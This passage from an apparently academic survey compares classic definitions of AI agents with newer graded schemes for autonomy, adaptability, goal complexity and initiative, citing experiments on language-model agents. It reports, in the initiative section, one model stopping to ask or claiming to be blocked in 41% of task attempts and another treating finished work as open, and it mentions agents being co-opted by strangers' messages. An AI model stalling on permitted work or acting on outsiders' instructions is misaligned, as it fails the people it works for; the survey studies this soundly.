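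The A.0 to A.5 scale does not cover refusal. A system at a higher level takes less direction from its principal, but it may still be unable to decline the instructions it receives. Wooldridge was also thinking mainly of requests from other agents, and an assistant could obey its principal perfectly while refusing everybody else.

That sort of refusal still matters. Shavit and colleagues discuss something close to it, and class it as a vulnerability when an attacker can co-opt or undermine an agent. So a weakness that would have counted against calling a program an agent in Wooldridge's sense is now a security problem that a highly agentic system may have. The older view has some merit, because an assistant that can spend its principal's money and does whatever a stranger's message tells it to is not usefully acting on the principal's behalf.

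### Autonomy as learning from experience

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call a system autonomous to the extent that "its behavior is determined by its own experience". This is another meaning of autonomy, unrelated to intervention or refusal. A system that acts entirely on knowledge its designer built in, and ignores what it perceives, has no autonomy in this sense.

Their example is a clock whose maker knows that its owner will travel from California to Australia on a particular date. The maker could build in a mechanism that adjusts the hands by six hours at the right time. The clock would behave correctly, but the intelligence would seem to belong to the maker. A huge table listing the best action for every possible history of perceptions would have the same defect. Even for chess, the table would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries, and if the environment changed in a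 way the designer hadn't expected, the program would be unable to adapt.

Russell and Norvig think this matters in practice because built-in assumptions can be false. A dung beetle digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone removes the ball on the way back, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. Russell and Norvig don't demand that an agent start with no built-in knowledge, however. Evolution gives animals enough reflexes to survive until they can learn for themselves, and a designer can reasonably do the same for a program.

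In a footnote, they observe that "autonomous" had also come to mean something like free from immediate human control, as in "autonomous land vehicle", and they call their own sense "stronger". Jennings and colleagues cite this book when they mention a stronger sense of autonomy.

Autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense can occur without autonomy in the ordinary sense, and vice versa, so "stronger" isn't quite the right word for theirs. The clock can run for years without human intervention, yet it has no autonomy as they define it. A music program could learn its owner's taste entirely from experience and still play nothing until the owner approved each song. In the graded schemes, the closest match to Russell and Norvig's sense is adaptability.

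Chan and colleagues quote a later edition of the same textbook, in which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge. They then use Bekey's definition for the factory robot. A robot that repeats programmed movements is highly autonomous under Bekey's definition but has almost no autonomy under the textbook's.

For language models, the answer depends on the fourth step of the procedure. A model learns most of its behaviour in training rather than from written rules. If the system in question is the model during training, this learning looks like its own experience. If the system is a product whose developer stopped training the model before release, the knowledge was built in from the start, much like the beetle's reflexes. Only what the product learns in use, for instance from saved notes, would then count towards its autonomy.

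### Grading the user's part

People were grading autonomy long before anyone rated language-model agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation for the remote control of undersea vehicles. ARC uses a newer scale for its own levels, which describes what the user still has to do.

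That scale comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to operate without involving its user. The user is whoever makes the initial request, either a human or another AI agent. They illustrate all five levels using one agent with the same model, tools and computer, and the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

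| Level | User's role | How the example agent works |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the research, while the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it; they divide up the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's views, such as which literature to explore further; the user can comment or pause it but cannot take over |
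| L4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only to get past obstacles or to approve something, such as a login or the format of the report |
| L5 | Observer | The agent writes the whole report alone, and the user can only read the activity logs or press an emergency off-switch |

Because only the division of labour changes, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy can be a design decision, separate from an agent's capability and its environment. Autonomy in this sense differs from independent execution, which is about what a system can reliably achieve. If a developer makes a very capable agent consult its user before every action, the agent has low autonomy on this scale, even though the underlying model could have done the task alone.

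Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, using an example similar to the factory robot. An agent that can use only a calculator, but runs constantly in the background and completes many calculations unsupervised, has high autonomy and low agency. They attribute its low agency to its lack of other tools, which limits its capacity to carry out intentions. Chan and colleagues give a different explanation for the robot, its narrow reach, although narrow reach and few tools often go together.

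Unlike the 1995 definition, the scale of user roles leaves out intervention by anyone except the user. For example, a driverless taxi's passenger may have nothing to do, while staff in a control room take over whenever the car gets stuck. The taxi would score near the top of the scale because its passenger is close to being an observer, but under the 1995 definition the staff's interventions would count against its autonomy.

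The names of the roles can also mislead, because "consultant" and "collaborator" describe the AI on one scale and the human on another. Lassiter and Bent sort autonomy scales by whether they grade the agent's task performance (as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's does), the AI's role, or the user's role. A 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues grades the AI's role, from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. Its level 2 consultant is an AI that does nothing until a human calls on it, whereas at L3 on the user-role scale, the user is the consultant and the agent runs the project.

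The 2025 AI Agent Index equates level 2 on this same scale with A.3. Judging by the wording alone, L3, where the user is a consultant, looks closer than L2, where the user is a collaborator. A system at A.3 does most tasks by itself and needs input for critical decisions. A consultant gives that kind of input, whereas a collaborator does a share of the work.

Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation." The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at L5. If it doesn't, a user gives it approvals typical of L4, then advice typical of L3, and so on until it succeeds. Confirming that an agent is at L1 takes five rounds, so they suggest starting from a guess at the level.

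The evaluation would detect a capable agent that stops to wait for permission, because the agent would get stuck in the first round. But the evaluation doesn't separate autonomy from capability, which was the purpose of the scale. An agent that never consults its user but is bad at the work would also fail the first round and end up at a lower level. Harder tasks could lower its level further without any change to its design.

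## Reactivity, adaptability and environmental complexity

Adaptability differs from reactivity in two ways, though it looks like its successor because a program that follows a fixed plan whatever happens would have neither. Reactivity, as Wooldridge and Jennings define it, requires a timely response to changes, including familiar ones. Shavit and colleagues define adaptability in terms of "novel or unexpected circumstances" and set no time limit.

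### Quick systems and adaptable systems

One of the agents in Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook is a refinery controller, which reads temperatures and pressures and opens or closes valves. Suppose it follows fixed rules and corrects every rise in pressure within a second, but then a gauge sticks at a low reading. The rules depend on working gauges, so the controller keeps adjusting the valves to suit the false reading. It still reacts as quickly as before, but it can't handle a situation its engineers didn't foresee.

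A travel chatbot that runs only when its user types a message can show the reverse case. A rail strike stops the trains, and the user needs another way to reach a wedding. The chatbot works out a route by bus and ferry, although nobody prepared it for a strike. Overnight, the ferry company cancels the crossing. The chatbot isn't running, so the user finds out at the harbour. The chatbot handled an unfamiliar situation well but missed a simple change that occurred between calls.

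The company that deploys the chatbot could make it detect changes to the ferry timetable without changing the model, by having the product check the timetable every ten minutes. A system's ability to detect changes therefore often depends on the product, while its ability to handle a strange request depends more on the model.

Writers in the 1990s already distinguished reactivity from adaptability. Franklin and Graesser list "reactive" and "learning" (also called "adaptive") as separate properties. They also describe an earlier classification by Brustoloni, in which a "regulation agent" reacts to each input as it arrives and always knows what to do, but neither plans nor learns. Russell and Norvig explain why an agent's speed can conflict with the range of situations it can handle. A reflex agent that brakes whenever the car in front brakes can be very efficient, but it works in a narrow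 range of situations. An agent that reasons about its goals seems less efficient, but when rain starts, it can revise its estimate of how well the brakes work and adjust all its driving to match, while the reflex agent would need many new rules.

The OpenAI term doesn't quite match the older "adaptive" either, which Franklin and Graesser use for an agent that changes its behaviour based on previous experience. A spam filter that learns from every correction is adaptive in this sense, yet a new kind of spam may get past it for a week. A language model with no memory between conversations may handle a completely new kind of request on the first attempt but learn nothing from it.

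### Experiments with time and novelty

In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three simple games that advance at a fixed rate, whether or not the agent has finished thinking. They measured time in tokens, the fragments of text a language model produces, and varied the games' difficulty separately from their speed. Agents that had to answer within each step kept up at every speed, but their average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.89 in easy games to 0.15 in hard ones. The average score of agents that planned at length fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as the time per step shrank from 32,000 tokens to 4,000. In Snake, one planner crashed into a wall because it was following a plan for a position the snake had already left.

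This separates speed from careful thought, but not quite from adaptability, since a Snake board with more obstacles is a harder version of a familiar problem. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing novelty. It trained the same small language model in several ways to play Snake and Frogger, and kept one of the four tasks in each game out of training.

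The version that acted without reasoning was quick, but it earned low rewards overall and 28% less on the unseen tasks than on the familiar ones. The version that had trained in games that wait for the player lost at least 97% of its reward when time was shortest. In Snake, with 200 tokens between updates, it scored 0.16 on familiar tasks and 0.17 on the unseen one, so its low scores came from the lack of time rather than the unfamiliar task.

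Schneider and colleagues then trained a version under gradually increasing time pressure and fed it new observations while it was still reasoning. With 200 tokens between updates, it scored 0.94 on familiar tasks and 0.89 on the unseen one. With 50 tokens, it scored 0.85 and 0.60. A system can evidently be both quick and adaptable, but the unseen task lowered this one's score much more when it had little time to think.

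The conflict also appears in office work. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, tested language models on a simulated smartphone whose clock keeps running while the model thinks. In one timed task, the model must message some colleagues about a cab and order one if nobody has replied after three minutes. The table shows the results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, at three settings for how much it reasons.

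| Reasoning setting | Adaptability tasks completed | Timed tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 19.2% | 5.2% |
| Low | 30.2% | 2.3% |
| High | 40.4% | 0.0% |

When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the model's thinking time, the high setting completed 34.4% of the timed tasks, so it could do much of the work but took too long.

Their "adaptability" is less demanding than OpenAI's, however. In one task, the user is meeting a friend to view a property and asks the model to update the calendar if the friend suggests another time. The change comes from outside, but the user has already said how to handle it. Another set of tasks, in which tools fail at random, is closer to "unexpected circumstances". GPT-5's score on those tasks also rose with more reasoning, from 13.1% to 35.4%.

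### What happened to timeliness

Only part of reactivity has been renamed as adaptability. The overlap is clearest in Wooldridge's 1999 chapter, where he contrasts agents with programs such as compilers. A compiler's programmer can assume that nothing relevant will change while the compiler turns an input into an output. An agent in a changing environment must respond to events that affect its goals or the assumptions behind its plan. For example, a delivery robot that finds a bridge closed has to react to a change and also adapt to an unexpected circumstance. But Wooldridge also wants the reaction to come in time to be "of some use". He warns against an agent that reacts so constantly that it never pursues a goal for long enough to achieve it, and he considered the problem of balancing reaction with the pursuit of goals essentially unsolved.

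Under the procedure, reactivity counts as "split" and its timeliness component as "dropped". Adaptability now covers response to unexpected change, and perception is part of efficacy in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme. None of the three graded schemes measures whether a system responds in time.

Two traces of timeliness remain. The OpenAI definition allows a goal to include a target speed, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest in a footnote that speed of action could improve their efficacy scale. A target speed covers deadlines set in advance, but it fits less well when a child runs into the road and the car has a second to brake. Russell and Norvig marked this difference by calling an environment "dynamic" if it can change while the agent deliberates, and "semidynamic" if only the agent's score changes as time passes, as in chess with a clock.

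Goodwin (1993), in *Formalizing Properties of Agents*, called an agent reactive if it responds quickly enough to events to succeed at its task. This definition predates the classic list and gives researchers a threshold they can test, so it had already dealt with the vagueness of "timely", which might be one reason to leave timeliness out. The game experiments go further and make timeliness a dimension, since researchers can shorten the interval between updates until the agent's score collapses.

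Without a separate entry for time, people can easily credit a system with reactivity because it adapts. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) repeat the classic definition of reactivity, which includes a timely response. They then find that language-model agents can show reactivity by "responding adaptively" to data in their prompts, but this finding doesn't address timing. They later mention the delay in producing an answer as a possible problem for real-time uses of a different agent design.

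### From kinds of environment to environmental complexity

Environmental complexity has no counterpart on the classic list. Wooldridge and Jennings mention environments only as examples in brackets (the physical world, a user, other agents, the internet, or perhaps all of these combined) and don't rank them. The closest precedent is in Russell and Norvig's textbook, which classifies environments by five yes-or-no questions, with each "yes" making an environment easier. The table gives their answers for two cases and compares the questions with OpenAI's examples of complexity, which are several domains, several stakeholders, long time horizons and several outside tools.

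| Question about the environment | Chess without a clock | Refinery | Closest OpenAI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessible: can the agent sense everything relevant to its choice? | Yes | No | None |
| Deterministic: do the current state and the agent's action settle what happens next? | Yes | No | Several stakeholders, loosely, because people are hard to predict |
| Episodic: can the agent choose well without thinking ahead? | No | No | Long time horizons |
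| Static: does everything stay the same while the agent deliberates? | Yes | No | None |
| Discrete: is there a limited number of distinct perceptions and actions? | Yes | No | None |

The lists can rank the same two environments in opposite orders. The refinery gets five noes under Russell and Norvig's scheme, which makes it as hard as the scheme allows, the same as taxi driving. By the OpenAI examples it looks fairly simple, because the controller works in one domain with no outside tools, although it may run for months. An assistant that arranges meetings across several departments using email, a calendar and a payment system would rate higher, even if little changes while it thinks. Shavit and colleagues give only examples, so a rater could also count rapid change as complexity, but raters may then disagree.

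A bigger change is that environmental complexity, once a description of the setting, has become a measure of the system's success in it. Russell and Norvig treat taxi driving as a hard environment regardless of the driver's skill. Shavit and colleagues rate the environments in which a system *can achieve its goal*, so a system that tries to drive a taxi and crashes would not earn a higher rating because driving is hard.

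The older classification depended partly on the agent. Russell and Norvig call an environment dynamic "for that agent", and they count poker as deterministic for a player who can keep track of the order of the cards. A busy road could be nearly static for an agent that thinks fast enough. But the classification didn't depend on whether the agent succeeded.

Wooldridge's 1999 version of the list falls in between, because it is about how hard an environment makes the designer's job. For example, the more accessible the environment, the simpler it is to build an agent for it. He also changed the definition of "static" slightly, leaving out thinking time and requiring that only the agent's own actions alter the environment. Russell and Norvig count chess without a clock as static, because the board stays the same while the player thinks. By Wooldridge's wording it should be dynamic, because the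 opponent moves pieces too.

In their book, Russell and Norvig also credit a system for success across many settings, but as part of its autonomy. They write that a truly autonomous agent should succeed in a wide variety of environments, "given sufficient time to adapt". This combines much of what Shavit and colleagues call adaptability and environmental complexity, and it sets no limit on how long the agent may take to adapt.

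Relative to the classic list, then, environmental complexity counts as "added", even though the idea is not new.

### Telling a hard goal from a hard environment

Once a system gets credit for the environments it can handle, environmental complexity is hard to separate from goal complexity, which in the OpenAI scheme includes how challenging the goal would be for a human. Separating them would require examples of a hard goal in an easy environment and the reverse.

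Beating a grandmaster at chess without a clock is a hard goal in an easy environment. Very few humans could do it, but the game is on the easy side for four of Russell and Norvig's five properties of environments, and it involves one domain, one opponent and no outside tools.

An easy goal in a hard environment is a more difficult case. Russell and Norvig give an exercise in which a robot vacuum cleaner has to clean a room and go home. It earns 100 points for each piece of dirt, loses one point for each action, and loses 1,000 if it switches itself off anywhere but home. The simplest room is an empty square with dirt spread evenly. Readers can then make the room L-shaped, add corridors, concentrate the dirt in certain places, or put in furniture, which the robot can't tell from a wall. The goal and the scoring stay the same, so only the environment seems to become more complex.

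But a human would also find it harder to clean a furnished suite than an empty room, so by the OpenAI definition, goal complexity rises with environmental complexity even though the goal is the same. A system that succeeds in the suite therefore gets credit on both dimensions for handling the same furniture. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have a similar difficulty, since they compare a complex goal to a maze, which is itself a kind of environment. The overlap matters less for them, though, because they have no separate dimension for environmental complexity and their efficacy scale grades environments by how consequential they are.

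The vacuum exercise also suggests a remedy. A rater can judge the difficulty of the goal in one plain, standard setting, then record the hardest setting in which the system still achieves it. This fits Goodwin's insistence on describing the agent, the task and the environment separately. The method works for cleaning, because an empty room still needs cleaning, but not for getting five departments to agree on a budget, because that goal doesn't exist without the departments.

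## Pro-activeness, goal complexity and planning

Wooldridge and Jennings defined pro-activeness in 1995 as goal-directed behaviour that an agent shows "by taking the initiative". The graded schemes split goal-directed behaviour among four terms. Chan and colleagues use goal-directedness, long-term planning and underspecification, while the other two schemes use goal complexity. The schemes dropped initiative, except at the very top of one scale.

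### One errand with two sets of instructions

Shavit and colleagues begin their white paper with a user who asks an assistant to "help me bake a good chocolate cake tonight". The assistant works out the ingredients, finds shops that sell them, and has them delivered with a printed recipe. Suppose a second user wants the same cake but tells the assistant to buy seven listed ingredients in set amounts from a particular shop, have them delivered by five o'clock, and print a specific recipe. Both users may receive the same shopping, but only the first request requires the assistant to work out the steps itself.

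| Term | Every step given | Only the aim given |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | The user has supplied the method | The assistant has to find a method |
| Goal-directedness | The assistant can work through the list without regard to the cake | Its choices have to serve the cake, for example when a shop has run out of cocoa |
| Long-term planning | The user has already made the plan | The recipe determines the ingredients, which determine the shops and the delivery time |
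| Goal complexity | The assistant buys one item after another | It has to divide the aim into subgoals and weigh price against quality and speed |

Chan and colleagues define underspecification as a lack of instructions for how to achieve a goal. A goal stated on its own usually leaves out other information too. The request for a cake, for example, omits how many people will eat it and whether any of them is allergic to nuts, and an agent can't learn either fact just by being good at finding methods.

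In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when this sort of information is missing. They deleted details about the goal, constraints, inputs or context from tasks that language models could already do. On one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved every complete version within three attempts. With one detail missing, it solved 44.7%, rising to 68.4% when a simulated user was available to answer questions. The size of the initial fall means little, because agents had always failed half of the altered tasks in that set in trials. The recovery is more interesting because it came from asking questions. Pu and colleagues also found that vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while deleting the detail may have made the gap easier to notice.

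An assistant that asks about allergies is behaving sensibly, but asking does not count towards underspecification, which measures how much a system can achieve without being told how. It may even count against the assistant's autonomy, because the assistant needed help.

Goal-directedness is the closest of the four terms to the 1995 wording, and very simple systems can qualify. A thermostat does, because it acts as if it were designed to keep a room at 20 degrees, even though its goal is simple and it makes no plans. The definition also requires a quantifiable objective, which the classic list did not. Taken literally, this would make an assistant that follows a shopping list more goal-directed than one that tries to make a good cake, because a completed list is easier to score. Chan and colleagues can't have intended that result.

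Their definition of long-term planning is similarly odd because it covers decisions that depend on one another over time "and/or" predictions about the distant future. A program that only forecast sea levels for the year 2100 would qualify, even if it made no decisions.

The decision-making half is closer to what most researchers mean by planning. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents that carry out long tasks, describes it as turning a request such as "resolve this issue" into a sequence of steps. Some systems write the whole plan before they act, while others plan one step at a time and look at each result before planning the next. According to *The Horizon Gap*, the choice depends on the uncertainty of the environment rather than the sophistication of the model. In one study it covers, agents working on well-defined data tasks did as well when they made a complete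 plan and revised it only when necessary as when they reasoned afresh before every step, and the complete plan used a half to a third of the tokens. A long plan may therefore show only that a system works in a predictable environment.

### Levels of goal complexity

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade goal complexity from GC.0 to GC.5. The cake can illustrate each level, with some additions to the menu.

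| Level | What the agent can do | A possible version of the errand |
|---|---|---|
| GC.0, no goal | It pursues no goal, and so is not an agent | A web page displays a recipe |
| GC.1, minimal | It pursues a single goal in a fairly direct way | It orders one named bar of chocolate |
| GC.2, low | It pursues a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions | It searches shop after shop for a rare chocolate and changes its search as it goes |
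| GC.3, intermediate | It breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | It chooses a recipe, orders the ingredients and prints the instructions |
| GC.4, high | It balances and sequences many subgoals, which may be difficult in themselves | It organises a dinner for eight people with different diets, one oven and a fixed budget |
| GC.5, unbounded | It does all of this, generates its own goals without limit, and interprets underspecified objectives | It takes up aims that nobody gave it, which need have nothing to do with cake |

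Although this scale is graded, GC.0 works as a yes-or-no test because a system without a goal is not an agent. The requirement that an agent have a goal is unchanged from the classic list.

The boundaries between the higher levels are less clear. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place AlphaGo at GC.2 and ChatGPT-3.5 at GC.3 because the chatbot responds sensibly to a range of complicated requests. But GC.3 requires breaking a complex goal into subgoals, and they also write that ChatGPT-3.5 lacks the reasoning to break sufficiently complex requests into subtasks.

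GC.5 has a different problem, because it combines interpreting underspecified objectives with generating goals, and these two abilities don't belong together. "Help me bake a good chocolate cake" is an underspecified objective, but an assistant can interpret it reasonably well by choosing a popular recipe and an ordinary size, without generating any goals of its own. Such an assistant has half of what GC.5 adds and perhaps not all of GC.4, so its level is unclear.

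### Measuring how complex a goal is

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest several ways to make the concept of goal complexity more precise. The most practical is plan length, the number of steps a system needs to reach the goal.

An experiment by Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, shows why this can mislead. The researchers gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers supplied the plan, and step 50 was no harder to understand than step 1. Yet even the best of seven models that answered without written reasoning made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. GPT-5, which reasoned first, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

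Small differences in a model's accuracy at each step make a large difference to the length of plan it can complete. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, it completes *t* steps with probability *p*ᵗ. Its chance of success falls below *s* after about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. The chance falls below one half at step 69 for a model that is right 99% of the time, and at step 693 for one that is right 99.9% of the time. Real models depart from this formula. Sinha and colleagues found that models answering without reasoning made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in the context. Still, a system can manage a plan ten times as long because it has become more reliable, even if its goals are as simple as before. Under the OpenAI scheme, that improvement would count as independent execution.

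Plan length can also understate complexity. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count setting a national interest rate as a complex goal, yet it ends in the announcement of a single number. They suggest a comparison with human effort, much as the research group METR measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. By that measure, setting the interest rate is complex, because economists spend weeks on it. But the measure still overstates the complexity of the running total, since adding up 2,000 numbers is also slow for people.

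A footnote mentions two measures from information theory. One is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest possible description of a goal and the conditions for achieving it. A list of a hundred unrelated groceries has a long description but is easy to buy, while the goal of winning at Go, including the rules, fits on about a page. The measure can therefore rank the shopping list as the more complex goal. No program can calculate the shortest description in general, so raters would have to estimate it.

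Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable the goal state is. If eight cakes are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. It is the same whether the assistant must find out which one the user wants or can deliver any of them, although the second task is much easier.

Their notes also connect the levels to computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one might take far longer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that goals at GC.1 typically correspond to problems in P, goals at GC.3 and GC.4 often correspond to problems in NP, and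 GC.5 goes beyond these classes to include undecidable problems, which no algorithm can solve in every case.

These links are too loose to use for assigning levels. GC.3 and GC.4 share a class, and GC.2 has none. Every problem in P is also in NP, and nobody has proved that the two classes differ. The classes also describe how hard a whole family of problems becomes as the input grows, whereas an agent usually faces one case of a fixed size. Seating guests so that enemies stay apart can be very hard for a large wedding, but a computer can try all 40,320 arrangements of eight people in a row in an instant. An agent at GC.5 also couldn't solve undecidable problems in general, however many goals it generated. For now, a rater has little choice but to use the verbal descriptions and count subgoals.

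### What happened to initiative

Shavit and colleagues generally assume that humans define a system's goals, but either the human or the system could still start the work. The travel assistant from 1995 served its principal's goal, yet it began looking for flights unasked. A scheme could exclude systems that set their own goals and still count starting work unasked towards agenticness.

Even the travel assistant started work because an email arrived. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of proactivity partly on the classic list and separates three triggers. An agent may look for useful work because of a user's ongoing request, because of an outside event, or because it reviews the situation by itself. The travel assistant's trigger was an outside event.

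An agent can go further and generate its own goals, even if it can choose only from a fixed set. *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) specifies how a self-governing factory robot would do this. The robot can adopt goals only from a fixed store, which includes fitting a tyre, recharging and pausing to cool down. It estimates how much each possible set of these goals would satisfy its motivations, given the goals it already has, and adopts the set with the greatest effect.

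GC.5 requires an agent to generate goals "in an unbounded way", so it covers neither the travel assistant nor this robot. No level is dedicated to initiative on a principal's behalf, which Wooldridge and Jennings illustrated. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel touch on such initiative elsewhere in their 2025 scheme. For example, they treat ChatGPT-3.5's need for a human to start each task as evidence of lower autonomy, but none of their autonomy levels mentions who starts a task.

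Researchers can measure initiative separately, at least in a limited form. In *AutoBuddy*, Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2026) simulated a company and gave an agent access to employees' email, chats, calendars and files. Without being told which tasks were outstanding, the agent had to list what an employee owed to others and then do each task in a separate session. They ran the agent with 17 language models on the same 120 tasks.

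They conclude that finding work and doing it are distinct capabilities, mainly because precision, roughly the share of listed tasks that were actually outstanding, had a correlation of only 0.27 with how well the models carried tasks out. But recall, the share of outstanding tasks that a model found, had a correlation of 0.65, so models that found more of the outstanding tasks also tended to carry tasks out better. Neither correlation is very reliable, because the sample was only 17 models.

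The results for individual models show this more clearly. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found 99% of the tasks, the best result of any model, but in 41% of its attempts to carry one out, it stopped to ask a question or reported that it was blocked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, ranked third at carrying out tasks, but it treated 99% of the finished items on its lists as still open.

This is still less initiative than the travel assistant showed. The experimenters' software started each search, and the tasks came from people's requests, whereas the travel assistant had to infer the need for a flight that nobody had requested.

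### The Autonomous Agency Scale

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) centres on initiative. It rates systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: goal formation, unprompted thinking, memory and identity over time, use of the surroundings, social behaviour, creative work and self-awareness. Each dimension gets an active score for behaviour during a task or conversation that a user began, and an ambient score for behaviour when no user is engaged and no task is under way.

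The levels mean roughly the same thing on every dimension. A system at level 0 is inert, at level 1 it responds to explicit triggers, at level 2 it follows rules or schedules, and at level 3 it adapts to context. At level 4 it initiates actions because of its own internal state, and at level 5 it sets and revises its own goals. No system that Presgraves assessed came close to level 5.

To reach level 4 when idle, a system must pass the Idle-Gap Test. The rater removes every trigger, including user prompts, scheduled jobs and events in the environment, and checks whether activity driven by the system's internal state continues. If it stops, the system can reach level 3 at most. The 1995 travel assistant would fail because it would have done nothing without the email.

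A program needs something to make it run, so the test has to allow for clocks. Presgraves distinguishes a clock that acts as a rule from one that only supplies computing time. If a program posts a quotation every hour, the clock determines the output. But a system's activity can count as self-directed if the clock only wakes it and its next action depends on its internal state in a way nobody could predict from the clock.

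| System | Average active score | Average idle score | Goal formation, active and idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airi, a companion system | 3.71 | 3.86 | 3 and 4 |
| Hermes, a task agent | 2.43 | 1.86 | 3 and 2 |
| Manus, a task agent | 2.43 | 0.71 | 3 and 0 |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | 2.29 | 0.57 | 3 and 0 |
| Siri, Apple's assistant | 1.71 | 0.29 | 2 and 0 |
| ChatGPT | 1.57 | 0.86 | 2 and 0 |

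The goal-formation scores separate the two halves of pro-activeness, goal-directed behaviour and initiative. Level 3 requires a system to adapt its subgoals to an assigned objective, and all three task agents reach it while they work. Level 4 requires long-term objectives that don't depend on user prompts. When idle, Manus and Claude Code score 0 on this dimension, and the task agents' only idle activity comes from schedules that users set up.

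However, the results are weak evidence about which systems have initiative. Presgraves did the scoring alone, and he also developed Airi, the only system to pass the test. He scored Airi after about eleven months of direct use and the other five from documentation and known product behaviour as of May 2026. He discloses all of this. He also designed the scale alongside the systems it was first meant to score, so its dimensions may suit Airi better than a coding agent.

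Airi's result depends heavily on the rule about clocks, because a timer helps keep it running. Presgraves concedes that a rater who rejected the distinction would cap the affected idle scores at level 2. If that cap applied to all six dimensions on which Airi scored 4 when idle, its idle average would fall from 3.86 to 2.14, not far above Hermes's.

It may also be easy to build a system that passes. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six ordinary language models in a loop that restarted them whenever they finished and kept a memory between cycles. Their instructions were that they had no task and could do what they wanted. In seven of the 18 runs, the model set itself a project. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 designed a search algorithm based on ants that leave "negative pheromones" to mark bad routes, wrote a program to test it, and found four bugs by working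 through the code, which it had no way to run. In four runs the model devised experiments on its own thinking, and in the other seven it explored philosophical questions about its nature.

Szeider's loop supplies computing time, and nobody could have predicted the ants from it, so this activity arguably meets the standard for self-direction. However, the prompt told the models to choose "proactively" what to explore. The models influenced what happened, since all three runs with o3 produced projects and all three with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. But they were active between tasks only because Szeider had built a loop around them. A product may therefore score 0 for idle behaviour because its developer left out such a loop.

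### Whether initiative is part of agency

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, makes the fullest case for making initiative central. Most current agents start work in response to a prompt, a schedule or some other outside trigger, and then decide how to do it. Ferreira argues that deciding whether anything needs doing now is more basic and comes first. He calls this the activation problem. In his example, a personal agent receives three signals within a short time: an urgent warning from a computer system at its user's workplace, several messages from the family about something at school, and a sign that the user has been still for hours. The work warning should come first, unless the messages report that a child is on the way to hospital, in which case they should. An agent could perceive all three signals perfectly and use every tool correctly, and still fail by interrupting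 the user three times.

None of the dimensions in the three graded schemes directly measures this kind of judgement. Two assistants could have the same agentic profile even if one notices an unpaid bill and the other waits until its user asks about bills. That difference affects how useful they are. It also affects how much control the user has, because a request is a natural point for a person to decide whether to involve the system.

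The argument against requiring pro-activeness is that many agents wait for instructions. Luck and d'Inverno complain that Wooldridge and Jennings, in an earlier paper, quoted a dictionary's first definition of "agent" as something that exerts power or produces an effect, but left out its second, "one who acts for another". On their view, serving a goal is enough to make something an agent. A solicitor who never calls a client unprompted is still the client's agent, and principal-agent theory, on which Chan and colleagues draw, also starts with a principal who delegates a task. Ferreira himself accepts that a system that acts only when told can meet his minimum requirements for an agent.

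More initiative isn't always better. Oh and colleagues asked 30 people to react to scenarios in which an agent helped without being asked. Their trust dropped sharply after a single intervention that didn't match the level of initiative they wanted, even when the work was correct, and it did not necessarily recover when the agent behaved as they wished again. They often rejected help that competed with what they were doing, but accepted help given while they slept, even when the result needed correcting. In Ferreira's theory, proactivity includes deciding to hold back, so waiting until night would count as good proactive behaviour.

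The objections seem strong enough to drop initiative as a condition of agency, which it was on the classic list. They are weaker reasons to leave it out of a graded scheme, where a system can score low on one dimension and still be an agent. The triggers that Oh and colleagues describe would give this dimension rough levels: agents that wait for a request, agents that respond to events, and agents that look for work themselves. Raters would also have to count unwanted interventions. Otherwise DeepSeek-V4-Pro would get credit for reopening finished work, which did not lower its score on the tasks that Chen and colleagues graded but would soon annoy a real employer.

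## Social ability and mental states, which were left out

None of the three graded schemes has a dimension for social ability, the classic property of interacting with other agents through a communication language. The other three classic properties each have at least a partial successor. The newer papers discuss other agents, but mostly as part of a system's surroundings or as a source of risk.

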